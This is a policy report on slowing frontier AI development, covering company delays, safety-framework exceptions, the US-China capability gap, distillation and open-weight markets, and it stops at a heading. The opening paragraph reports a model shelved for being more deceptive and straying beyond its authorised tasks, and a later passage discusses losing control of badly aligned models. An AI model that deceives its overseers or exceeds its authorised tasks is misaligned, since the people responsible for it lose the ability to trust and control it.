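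OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, reported in September that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had found that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

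Anthropic delayed its next model at an earlier stage, postponing pretraining, the long first phase of building a model, by at least six weeks. Amodei said the company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. No security incident had forced the delay, and he was willing to extend it.

He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project's model estimates that the postponement delayed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic may release a product six weeks late, which competitors can exploit, but its research continued during the postponement, so it could start training with better methods than it would have had six weeks earlier. A delay like this can therefore do a company considerable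 commercial harm while barely slowing the field.

OpenAI's decision to shelve a model reduces spillover, because rivals cannot train on the outputs of a model that nobody outside the company can use. It does not necessarily slow OpenAI, which could still use such a model internally. Anthropic's waiting period, by contrast, restricts the company's own research but gives customers, and anyone trying to distil the model, immediate access.

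There is little evidence that rivals gained from any of this. In early December, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still had the strongest public models. Investors had not obviously lost interest either. In late September, after OpenAI had paused some of its work, it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. But it had put off going public until it could "make confident safety decisions", according to Basu. Anthropic went public less than two weeks before Amodei revealed the training delay.

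These are weak tests. The delays were short, and the two companies slowed some of their work within months of each other, so neither faced a close rival that was clearly racing throughout. A follower could also have narrowed the gap by several weeks without changing the ranking. An outsider deciding whether to build a new data centre would hardly have changed its plans over a six-week pause.

### Promises that depend on rivals

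In published safety frameworks, leading developers promise stronger safeguards as their models become more dangerous. Some of these promises have allowed exceptions if a rival behaves worse.

In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI would have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards would still have to be stronger than the other developer's.

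Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar exception in 2025. The company might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent protection. It reasoned that it would then add little to the danger. It promised that, in that case, it would publicly acknowledge the risk and press the US government for regulation.

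Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Time reported that the company had dropped its promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It now promised to delay development if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The promise to delay would therefore no longer apply if an outsider took the lead.

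Suppose a newcomer releases a model that can guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen, and does nothing to block such requests. Under the 2025 wording, a large developer could confirm the danger, announce a change and drop some of its own model's safeguards. A third company could then point to two rivals with weaker safeguards. Each company might be right that it had added little to the danger, even though together they had removed most of the earlier protection.

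The newcomer could have this effect without leading the field or winning any customers from the incumbents. If it had released the model's weights, it could not undo the damage by withdrawing the model. The usual measure of leakage would miss the problem, since total spending on frontier research might not change.

The case for such exceptions is reasonable when the danger is misuse. If anyone can get the same help from an unguarded model, one company's filters may protect very few people and send customers to the least careful supplier. The case is much weaker when the danger is that a developer loses control of its own model, because a second badly aligned system adds its own risk even if one already exists.

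### Whether pacing protects incumbents

Dave Karpf, who has long studied technology executives' manifestos, accepted that Amodei's concern was genuine but objected to letting him design the remedy. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argued that the September proposals all benefited Anthropic, which was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. He added that Amodei wanted the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already did.

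Karpf argued that embedded evaluators would lack the influence of bank supervisors, because no law requires companies to admit them and they have no heavy government fines behind them. If they earn much less than the staff beside them, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company, and if the industry pays them equally well, they will depend on it. He compared the arrangement to that between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

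Smaller developers had also complained about the incumbents' access to government. In early August, the White House discussed rules for frontier models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller labs were unhappy about the secrecy. They would struggle to prepare for rules they could not read, and had reason to wonder whether larger competitors had helped write them.

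Amodei's second essay answers part of the criticism. He now wants the law to require embedded evaluators and to give public agencies a role in testing. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules, and courts to hold companies liable for harm even when they have complied with the new law. A company that only wanted protection from regulation would be unlikely to ask for either. It is still unclear who would pay the evaluators, and the cost of assessments and audits would still be harder for small companies to cover because they have less revenue.

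The waiting period, however, would probably favour followers. It applies to models that are significantly more capable, and Anthropic's voluntary version applies only to models that advance the frontier. A developer that is catching up might be able to use its new model for research immediately, while the leader has to wait. Such a rule would shorten the incumbents' lead rather than protect them from competition, and a shorter lead is a problem if outsiders are less careful.

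### Whether an agreement would be legal

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Subscribers pay for access to improving models, so a slowdown could leave them with a worse product for the same money.

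The plaintiffs would need to show that the companies made an agreement, which American law on collusion requires. Executives who separately conclude that progress is too fast have not necessarily made one, but a company that announces its own delay and urges competitors to follow can look as if it is inviting them to collude. If the plaintiffs did prove an agreement to limit output, good intentions might not be a defense under the case law that Felstead described.

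Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that the companies could hold safety talks without risking prosecution. Altman replied that safety work did not have to wait for a waiver. Both positions are reasonable, depending on what the companies want to do. They can share test methods or admit evaluators without limiting competition much, but a joint cap on training would directly restrict output.

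The legal risk makes the problem of outsiders worse. A company that fears a lawsuit can still slow down alone, but then all its competitors are outsiders, including those that were willing to join it. A waiver would let the willing companies act together, but everyone else could still race. Legislation could avoid both problems within the United States, because companies that obey a legal limit are not colluding and domestic newcomers have to obey it too.

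### How much time the lead can buy

Critics of pacing often argue that it is futile because China will not slow down. Lawfare noted that American companies used this argument for years. Amodei still thinks a full pause would be a mistake, partly because authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first.

Amodei's reply to the objection is that the United States has a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions, and that it can slow China down by other means. Mowshowitz (2026) summarised and endorsed this reply in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei supports three bills intended to slow China down, including the Chip Security Act. Anthropic has argued that democracies hold a substantial lead in compute, which it attributes to innovation and American export controls. Lawfare questions whether China is racing at all, since Beijing discouraged its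 labs from buying an Nvidia chip that was better than the domestic ones available to them.

The AI Futures Project agrees that a domestic slowdown is worth having but thinks the American lead over China is much too short for a slowdown to be enough. Lifland wrote that making the risk very small would take many years, and that the lead is "nowhere near that long". He doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align a superintelligent system, even with AI helping them. The group therefore thinks an international agreement will probably be necessary.

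Much of this dispute is about how long the safety work will take. If another six months would make a large difference, an eight-month lead would be very useful even if China never slowed down. If the work takes five years, the same lead would cover only a small part of it. Amodei's target of a year or two is between these, but still longer than the lead closed models had over open-weight ones in late 2025.

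How long developers can slow down before a competitor passes them also depends on who takes part. By Amodei's description of the race, if Anthropic slowed down alone, an American rival would pass it within a few months at most. If all the American companies slowed down together, their closest competitors would be abroad, and they could hold back for longer. This is a good reason to start with a domestic agreement, even one that cannot last.

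The AI Futures Project proposes stopping AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to convince China that the United States is serious, and then trying to negotiate a joint slowdown. The pause would use up part of the American lead, so if talks failed, the United States would have less room for caution than before. If China was determined to race regardless, the group would have American companies resume work as slowly as they could without losing, so their pace would depend on that of Chinese labs. The United States would meanwhile look for ways to slow China down.

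## Chinese labs

If all the leading American developers slowed down together, their closest competitors would be in China. The main ones are DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) and Zhipu (which makes GLM and calls itself Z.ai abroad). During 2026, well-informed people put these labs from a few weeks to a year behind the Americans. They disagreed largely because they were measuring different things.

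### Measuring the gap

The most carefully documented estimate of the gap between Chinese and American models comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In April, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering cybersecurity, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It concluded that the model was about eight months behind the best American ones.

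CAISI adapted its method from school testing, treating each AI model as a student and each task as an exam question. It gives every model an ability score, θ, and every task a difficulty score, δ. The chance that a model solves a task is 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ)), so a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI finds the scores that best fit all the results, giving the five fields equal weight. DeepSeek V4 scored roughly the same as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

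DeepSeek's own figures had put V4 level with American models only two months old. The difference came mostly from the choice of tests. In one mathematics competition, V4 scored 97 percent and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 100. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. A developer can choose which results to report, and its training data may include questions from public tests. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results.

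The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index and compares when each country's models reached a given score. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. For example, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 144.6 in December 2025, about the same as OpenAI's o4-mini in April. The margin of error on DeepSeek's score is wide enough to change that lag by several months.

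More recent figures suggest a smaller gap. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind closed ones on average since January 2026. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and Mozilla reported the same gap for Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives the impression that there is hardly any gap between American and Chinese models. Its comparison uses Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In March the top American model was 39 points, or 2.7 percent, ahead of the top Chinese one, as Hajdari (2026) reported in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*. By the usual formula for such rankings, a 39-point lead means that voters prefer the American model about 56 percent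 of the time. Business Today (2026) quoted the Stanford report's conclusion that the gap "has effectively closed".

The percentage is not very informative, because the zero point of Arena's scale is arbitrary. If every score were a thousand points lower, the same 39-point lead would be 8 or 9 percent. Voters also ask many ordinary questions that both models can answer well, so votes understate differences on hard tasks.

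Other percentages are just as hard to convert into months. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May. By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 percent.

### Kimi K3 and after

Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July. In May, Amodei had put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). After the release, several people lowered their estimates of the overall gap. The newsletter Interconnects suggested three to five months. Ion Stoica, a co-founder of Arena, said two to three months, according to the Chinese news site Guancha's *中国AI只差两三个月* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk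 of the American Enterprise Institute thought the gap was close to "a matter of weeks", as quoted in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

Moonshot's own results were good but more modest. K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, but beat the newer Claude Fable 5 on only 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

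Government testers found a much larger gap in hacking. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. The testers also asked models to turn known flaws in browser software into working attacks. The best American models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks on average, while K3 never did. The testers had disabled the American models' safeguards, and they called these results preliminary.

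The same Chinese model can therefore be a few weeks behind in user votes and much further behind in hacking. Developers want to slow down because of what the most capable models could do, so difficult technical tests should count for more than votes.

By December the evidence was still mixed. According to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro had taken 93 days to match an earlier American model on one index, but it scored about 46 on another, 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that every benchmark reflects the period in which it was made, so judging several years of models by one set of benchmarks is a mistake.

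A reasonable estimate for late 2026 is that Chinese labs are three to eight months behind the best public American models. If American developers slowed to half speed while Chinese labs continued at full speed, the Chinese labs would catch up in six to 16 months. By then, the slowdown would have delayed the frontier by three to eight months.

The gap is probably larger, because these comparisons leave out models that American companies have not released. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April, and in September it still did not offer the later Mythos 5 to the public. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Chinese labs may have unreleased models too, but they have less compute for training models they don't sell.

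### Research and chips

Chinese progress comes partly from the labs' own research. Even Anthropic's *2028* (2026), which argues for tighter restrictions on these labs, calls their talent world-class. The labs have also become good at making models cheap to run. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model in ability and price, and found V4 cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, though it used the prices developers charge, which may not cover their costs. A lab cannot learn this efficiency just by reading a rival's answers, which reveal little about how the rival runs its model.

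The labs' supply of Chinese-made chips is small. Anthropic cites an analysis that expects Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier, to produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Chinese factories lack the extreme ultraviolet machines needed to make the most advanced chips, and they cannot make large quantities of the high-bandwidth memory these chips also need. However, the 4 percent figure exaggerates any one Chinese lab's disadvantage, because Nvidia's chips go to customers worldwide.

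Chinese labs also use foreign chips. They bought some legally, and smugglers supply others. Anthropic believes that gaps in the export controls have helped the labs stay close. But there is no reliable public count of smuggled chips, so nobody can say how much those chips contribute.

Renting Nvidia chips is easier than smuggling them, because a Chinese company can use chips in a data centre abroad without importing them. This access appears to have mattered a great deal to Moonshot, since the company reportedly expects a long delay if it loses it.

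These contributions depend on one another, so it makes little sense to assign each a fixed share of Chinese progress. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and a lab that trains a model on answers copied from a rival still needs chips.

### Distillation

To distil a stronger model, a lab collects large numbers of that model's answers and trains its own model on them. The stronger model's written reasoning is especially valuable because it shows how the model reached an answer. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) pointed out that distillation is not in itself illegal. But Anthropic does not sell access in China, and Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competitors.

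On 8 September the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", and said the Chinese government probably knew about it. They also said that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5.

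The agencies' advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But according to Epoch AI's records, OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in late September. The agencies may have had later updates of V3 in mind, but the advisory is a weak basis for deciding which American model contributed to which Chinese one.

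Anthropic has published more precise figures on attempts to copy its models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. By September it had caught campaigns by seven Chinese labs. The table shows the five labs for which *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) gave totals.

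| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Fraudulent or proxy accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May–July | nearly 5,000 in one of two groups |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May–July | 5,380 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | no figure |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 in one ten-day campaign |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | over 1,500 |

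The periods differ, so the totals are misleading as a ranking. Per day, DeepSeek's traffic was more than three times Moonshot's.

Some of this traffic came from the labs' customers. Over ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. DeepSeek did the same with some of its customers. This could distort comparisons between models, since a tester who used either company's own service might unknowingly have graded Claude. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4, it avoided this problem by running its own copy of the model on rented chips.

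China's commerce ministry rejected the American accusation the next day. A spokesperson called distillation a common and "essentially neutral" technique that American companies also use, and accused Washington of a double standard (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry has a point about the technique, which Anthropic also calls legitimate, but that does not excuse using false identities or stolen payment cards, which is Anthropic's main complaint.

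The published figures show how much the labs wanted American outputs, but not how much the outputs improved their models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) noted that neither the agencies nor Anthropic had measured distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than the labs collected, but has not said how large they were.

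An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated uses of the outputs of American models.

### Whether a slowdown would slow them too

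A halt to new American releases would also slow Chinese labs if they mostly follow American ones, because they would have nothing newer to copy. If they instead advance mostly through their own work, they would keep their pace and take the lead.

Chinese labs sometimes appear to follow American ones. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Zhipu first tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills but gave up because of the model's safeguards. It then turned to an older Claude model and another American developer's best model, whose safeguards it considered weaker. Kimi K3 was far behind in hacking in government tests. This gap is consistent with Chinese labs progressing fastest where American models' answers are easiest to get, although American labs may simply have worked harder on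 hacking.

The timing of Kimi K3 suggests that Moonshot did much of the work itself. Fable 5 only came out in June, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. Training a model of K3's size normally takes months, so Moonshot could have used Fable's answers only in the last stages. It could have used older American models earlier, but a lab that only imitated them would have struggled to beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 tests.

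Chinese models have also led some rankings. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 topped a global ranking for agentic coding, in which models carry out programming tasks largely on their own. This doesn't prove that Chinese labs can do without American models, because a lab can combine what it learns from several of them and surpass them all in one skill. On Epoch AI's overall index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American.

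The average gap of seven months is also consistent with either copying or independent work. A lab that copied each new American model after a delay would stay about seven months behind, and so would an independent lab that started later and worked at the same speed.

Better evidence could come from models that Chinese labs cannot use. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. If Chinese labs match Mythos as quickly as they match public models, they can do without American outputs. If they match public models in four months but need a year or more for abilities that only Mythos has, access to those outputs must matter a great deal. The comparison will be imperfect because the public Fable models may pass on some of the same abilities, and knowing that something is possible helps a competitor even without examples to train on.

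Stronger defences offer another test. Claude now summarises its internal reasoning, which makes stolen transcripts less useful for training, and Anthropic added further protection with Fable 5.1. If these measures work and Chinese progress slows soon afterwards, that would suggest the labs depend on distillation. But the United States also restricted the labs' access to compute in November, so if they slow down in 2027, it will be hard to tell which change was responsible.

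A more convincing test would be to train two copies of a model with the same compute, one with outputs from American models and one without, and compare the results. Chinese labs could do this most accurately but have little reason to publish what they find. American researchers could approximate it by further training an open-weight Chinese model.

If American developers stopped releasing new models, even a Chinese lab that depends heavily on them could keep catching up for a while. The models already on sale would remain available, and Chinese labs have not yet learned everything they can from them. The labs could also keep using these models as research assistants. Alibaba used Claude to build training environments and study model designs, and MiniMax used it to write and review code.

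Chinese labs' dependence on copying American models would matter more once they had nearly caught up, because they would have little left to copy. Withholding new models would then keep American labs ahead for longer without slowing their own research. An agreement that slowed research but left current models on sale would let Chinese labs close the gap.

Chinese labs probably copy a good deal but also do substantial research of their own, and would slow down somewhat without new American models. Even a modest slowdown would be valuable, since losing about a sixth of their speed would stretch an eight-month delay to a year.

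### Limits on chips and rented computing

Governments can restrict Chinese labs' compute, so supporters of pacing do not have to rely on those labs slowing down by themselves. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Earlier controls mainly limited which chips could go to China, so labs there could still rent the restricted chips abroad.

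The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if the rule cuts off all its access to overseas data centres. EconoTimes reported that the gap had been six months, and that Zhipu's GLM-5.5, previously expected in November, might not arrive until 2027.

Doubling the time between releases would not necessarily halve Moonshot's speed, because each new model could be a bigger improvement. If its speed did halve, though, American developers could also halve theirs and keep their lead indefinitely. The forecast assumes that the rule works completely, but labs may get licences, rent smaller amounts from many providers or make more use of Chinese chips.

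Anthropic makes the most detailed case that controls work. It argues that compute limits Chinese labs more than anything else, because researchers need chips to discover better methods as well as to train large models. Executives at top Chinese labs have said much the same. An executive at a large cloud company described the effect of getting more American chips as "huge, really huge". Anthropic cites a study estimating that tighter restrictions would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. It thinks closing loopholes and disrupting distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

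A lead that long would allow for the extra year or two of safety research Amodei wants, even if Chinese labs never slowed down. Anthropic competes with these labs and would benefit commercially from the restrictions, so the estimate deserves some caution. But the argument that compute matters does not depend only on Anthropic's claims, since Chinese executives have little to gain by exaggerating their weakness to investors.

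Controls would also reduce leakage, because Chinese labs could not buy many of the chips that American developers gave up during a slowdown. Developers elsewhere could still buy them.

Critics argue that export controls push China to make its own chips. Chinese labs that cannot buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei instead, and their money helps it build factories that would remain after the controls ended. Anthropic replies that Beijing launched its main chip programmes years before the controls and that Chinese manufacturers still lack essential machines. The early start shows that China already wanted its own chips, but the controls may have made it try harder.

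A shortage of chips has already changed how Chinese companies work. DW (2026) reported that American curbs led them to concentrate on open models with "good enough" technology, and Reuters linked their growing use of distillation to the same shortage. Some of these adaptations would help them even if they later had plenty of chips. However, labs that distill because they lack compute become more dependent on American model releases, so a halt to those releases would slow them more.

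Chip limits may also affect safety. Hajdari reported that many Chinese labs lack the compute for extensive safety training and have focused on capability. According to Anthropic, only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of last year. If a lab has to choose between safety work and catching up, having fewer chips could make its models less capable without making them safer.

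The effect of controls depends heavily on how long a slowdown needs to last. New chip factories take years to build, so over one or two years controls are likely to hold China back more than they help it. If safety research needs five or ten years, Chinese suppliers will have much longer to catch up, and the loss of goodwill will do more harm.

### How China answered the pacing proposals

China showed no sign of wanting to slow down after the American employees published their statement in July, according to Hajdari. At a conference in Shanghai earlier that month, President Xi Jinping had urged countries to seize the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI. However, China signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI safety and has held talks on the subject with Washington.

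Amodei's September essay drew a much angrier response. Besides asking developers to slow down, he had urged the United States not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines that make them, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. China's commerce ministry called the essay "further proof" that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

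The Global Times published criticism from three Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecoms and technology policy, said Amodei accepted that pacing would eventually need Chinese cooperation but was openly trying to slow China and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, who directs robotics research at an institute in Shenzhen, objected to describing AI as a technology that decides national security and the future of civilisation. He said this description turns an AI company from an ordinary business into "strategic infrastructure".

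These objections, as Stan reported them, were mainly to the proposal's terms and the motives behind it. Amodei's answer to Xiang is that American companies cannot risk slowing down if Chinese labs are about to catch up, so an early American slowdown depends on the controls. From Beijing's perspective, China would have to accept being further behind before serious negotiations start.

The distillation dispute has added to the distrust. The American agencies made their accusation shortly before planned US-China talks, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). China's commerce ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. Three days later, Amodei published his essay calling for tighter controls.

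## Open-weight developers

Chinese labs publish many of the best open-weight models, but American and French companies publish them too, and the consequences are much the same whoever does it. A closed developer that regrets a release can add filters, ban a customer or switch the model off. An open-weight developer can do none of these once other people hold copies. If it joined a restraint agreement, it could promise not to publish its next model but could not withdraw models it had already published.

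Publishing a model's weights also lowers the price of using it. Any company with enough chips can host an open model and sell access to it. Several usually do, and none can charge much more than the model costs to run, because customers can switch to another host. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), a study by a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many models, counted 131 companies serving models, up from 78 a year earlier. But running costs can rise, because hosts need the same scarce chips as everyone else. In August DeepSeek at least doubled its prices for its models' output, the first increase in an open model's list price recorded in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

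Some open-weight developers don't need to make money from the model itself. *Amazon is entering the AI price wars* (Fried, 2026) points out that Amazon can give away its Ergo model and still earn money by running it for customers. Amazon's data centres also serve Anthropic's models, so it profits whether a customer picks those or Ergo. In 2014, OPEC hoped that low prices would drive out shale companies, which depended on selling oil. Amazon doesn't depend on selling its model, so incumbents would have little chance of driving it out by cutting their prices. Moonshot and Mistral are more vulnerable to price cuts because they have no comparable cloud business.

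### When incumbents withhold a stronger model

Suppose a company pays for a closed model and expects a better version, but the developer holds it back. The old model works as well as before, but open models keep improving, and the company can cheaply test each new one on its own tasks. At first the open models are cheaper but worse. Once one of them is just as good, the developer has to cut its price or lose the customer.

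Recent releases give a rough idea of how soon this could happen. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December. The Next Web reported in October that Mistral had released the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model. Amazon (2026) compared both with Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and several closed models. Two of the three tests used tasks that Amazon had kept out of Ergo's training data, and the third, DeepSWE, is a public coding benchmark. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model completed.

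| Model | Amazon's coding test | Amazon's very long tasks | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ergo (open) | 65.4 | 20.5 | 74.2 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | 58.6 | 13.1 | 77.9 |
| Mistral Large 4 (open) | 39.4 | 7.5 | 59.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed, current) | 85.3 | 60.1 | 71.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra (closed, current) | 80.8 | 44.9 | 71.2 |
| GPT-5.5 (closed, previous) | 55.3 | 7.3 | 69.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed, previous) | 40.8 | 5.7 | 60.1 |

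Ergo is 20 points behind Opus 5.5 on the coding test and 40 points behind on very long tasks, but it beats both closed models of the previous generation on all three tests. If Anthropic and OpenAI had withheld their current models, the best model in Amazon's comparison would have been Ergo, which anyone can download. Mistral Large 4, a weaker model, is about level with Opus 4.8.

Amazon ran most of these tests itself, and tasks from its own businesses may suit its own model. On another public benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 63 percent and Ergo 46. Open-weight developers might also have made less progress without the newest closed models to learn from.

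Ergo is much cheaper to use than Opus 5.5. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) put its cost on the coding test at a tenth of Opus 5.5's. Amazon reported an average of $1.41 per task, so Opus 5.5 would cost about $14. Over 100 tasks, a customer who chose Ergo would save about $1,270 but have 20 more failures to fix. Ergo is the better choice if fixing a failure costs less than about $64. Many companies would pay an engineer more than that to fix one, so they have good reason to buy Opus 5.5. They would not have the same reason to pay more for Opus 4.8, which fails more often than Ergo.

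Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a leading model, on 9 June, suspended it three days later to comply with an American export-control order, and restored access on 1 July. While Fable 5 was suspended, Zhipu's open GLM-5.2 arrived on Vercel's AI Gateway, a service that connects companies' software to many models, at about a fifth of the price of Opus 4.8. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) shows that daily use of GLM-5.2 on the gateway grew about fiftyfold between its arrival on 16 June and the end of the month.

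Fable's absence probably explains little of that growth. A new model's usage starts near zero, and GLM-5.2 took much of its traffic from older GLM models. Fable's customers had used it for only a few days and could go back to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's share of spending on the gateway fell from 65 percent in May to 61 percent in June, but it had been close to the June level in April. A restraint agreement would withhold models for much longer, giving customers more time to find alternatives.

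Customers are used to switching models. Cawley (2026) reported in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* that models on Vercel's gateway have a half-life of about six weeks. According to Vercel, 81 percent of the gateway's traffic in July went to models that had not been on it six months earlier. Some of those customers only moved to a newer model from the same developer. If that developer stopped releasing new models, customers who wanted something newer would have to go to a competitor.

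### How much business has moved

Developers measure and price use in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. On Vercel's gateway, open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 11 percent in April to 29 percent in June. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reported that it reached 56 percent in August, and *Vercel-Index* (heise online, 2026) reported in October that it had passed 70 percent. On OpenRouter, their share rose from 31 percent in early December 2025 to 78 percent in late November 2026.

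Much less of the spending has moved to open-weight models. They accounted for under 4 percent of spending on Vercel's gateway in June and 14 percent in August. On OpenRouter, closed models still account for nearly three-quarters of spending. These shares imply that customers pay roughly eight to ten times as much per token for closed models as for open ones.

Token counts also exaggerate how much work open models do. AI agents reread their earlier work at every step, so the average agent request on OpenRouter in October used 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request from a person. By November, agents accounted for 79 percent of OpenRouter's tokens but 54 percent of spending.

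Closed developers have lost market share, but their sales have grown. From early January to late November, the number of tokens OpenRouter's customers paid for grew 52-fold, while their spending grew only 8.4-fold because the average price fell by 84 percent. By late November, customers were spending about six times as much on closed models as they had spent on all models in early January. Much of the open models' growth seems to come from new work that would have been too expensive at closed models' prices.

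Customers still buy closed models for work where mistakes have serious consequences. In June Anthropic received at least 72 percent of Vercel customers' spending on coding agents, back-office agents and app building. Mozilla, citing a survey of developers, reports that open models reach production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, and attributes this more to a lack of deployment tools than to a lack of ability. But closed models are much better at some demanding tasks. In a test of finding several facts in a very long text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 41 percent.

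Incumbents therefore have little routine work left to lose in a slowdown, at least on these platforms. Demanding work brings in most of the money, and customers pay extra to use closed models for it because those models are clearly better. If incumbents stopped improving their models and open models caught up, incumbents could lose much of the income that funds their research.

Lambert (2026) warns in *How big is the open model economy today?* that all measurements of open models' adoption are "incredibly imprecise". Vercel and OpenRouter make it easy to switch between models, so they probably attract customers who compare prices. Their figures leave out companies that buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI and companies that run open models on their own machines.

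### If every developer published everything

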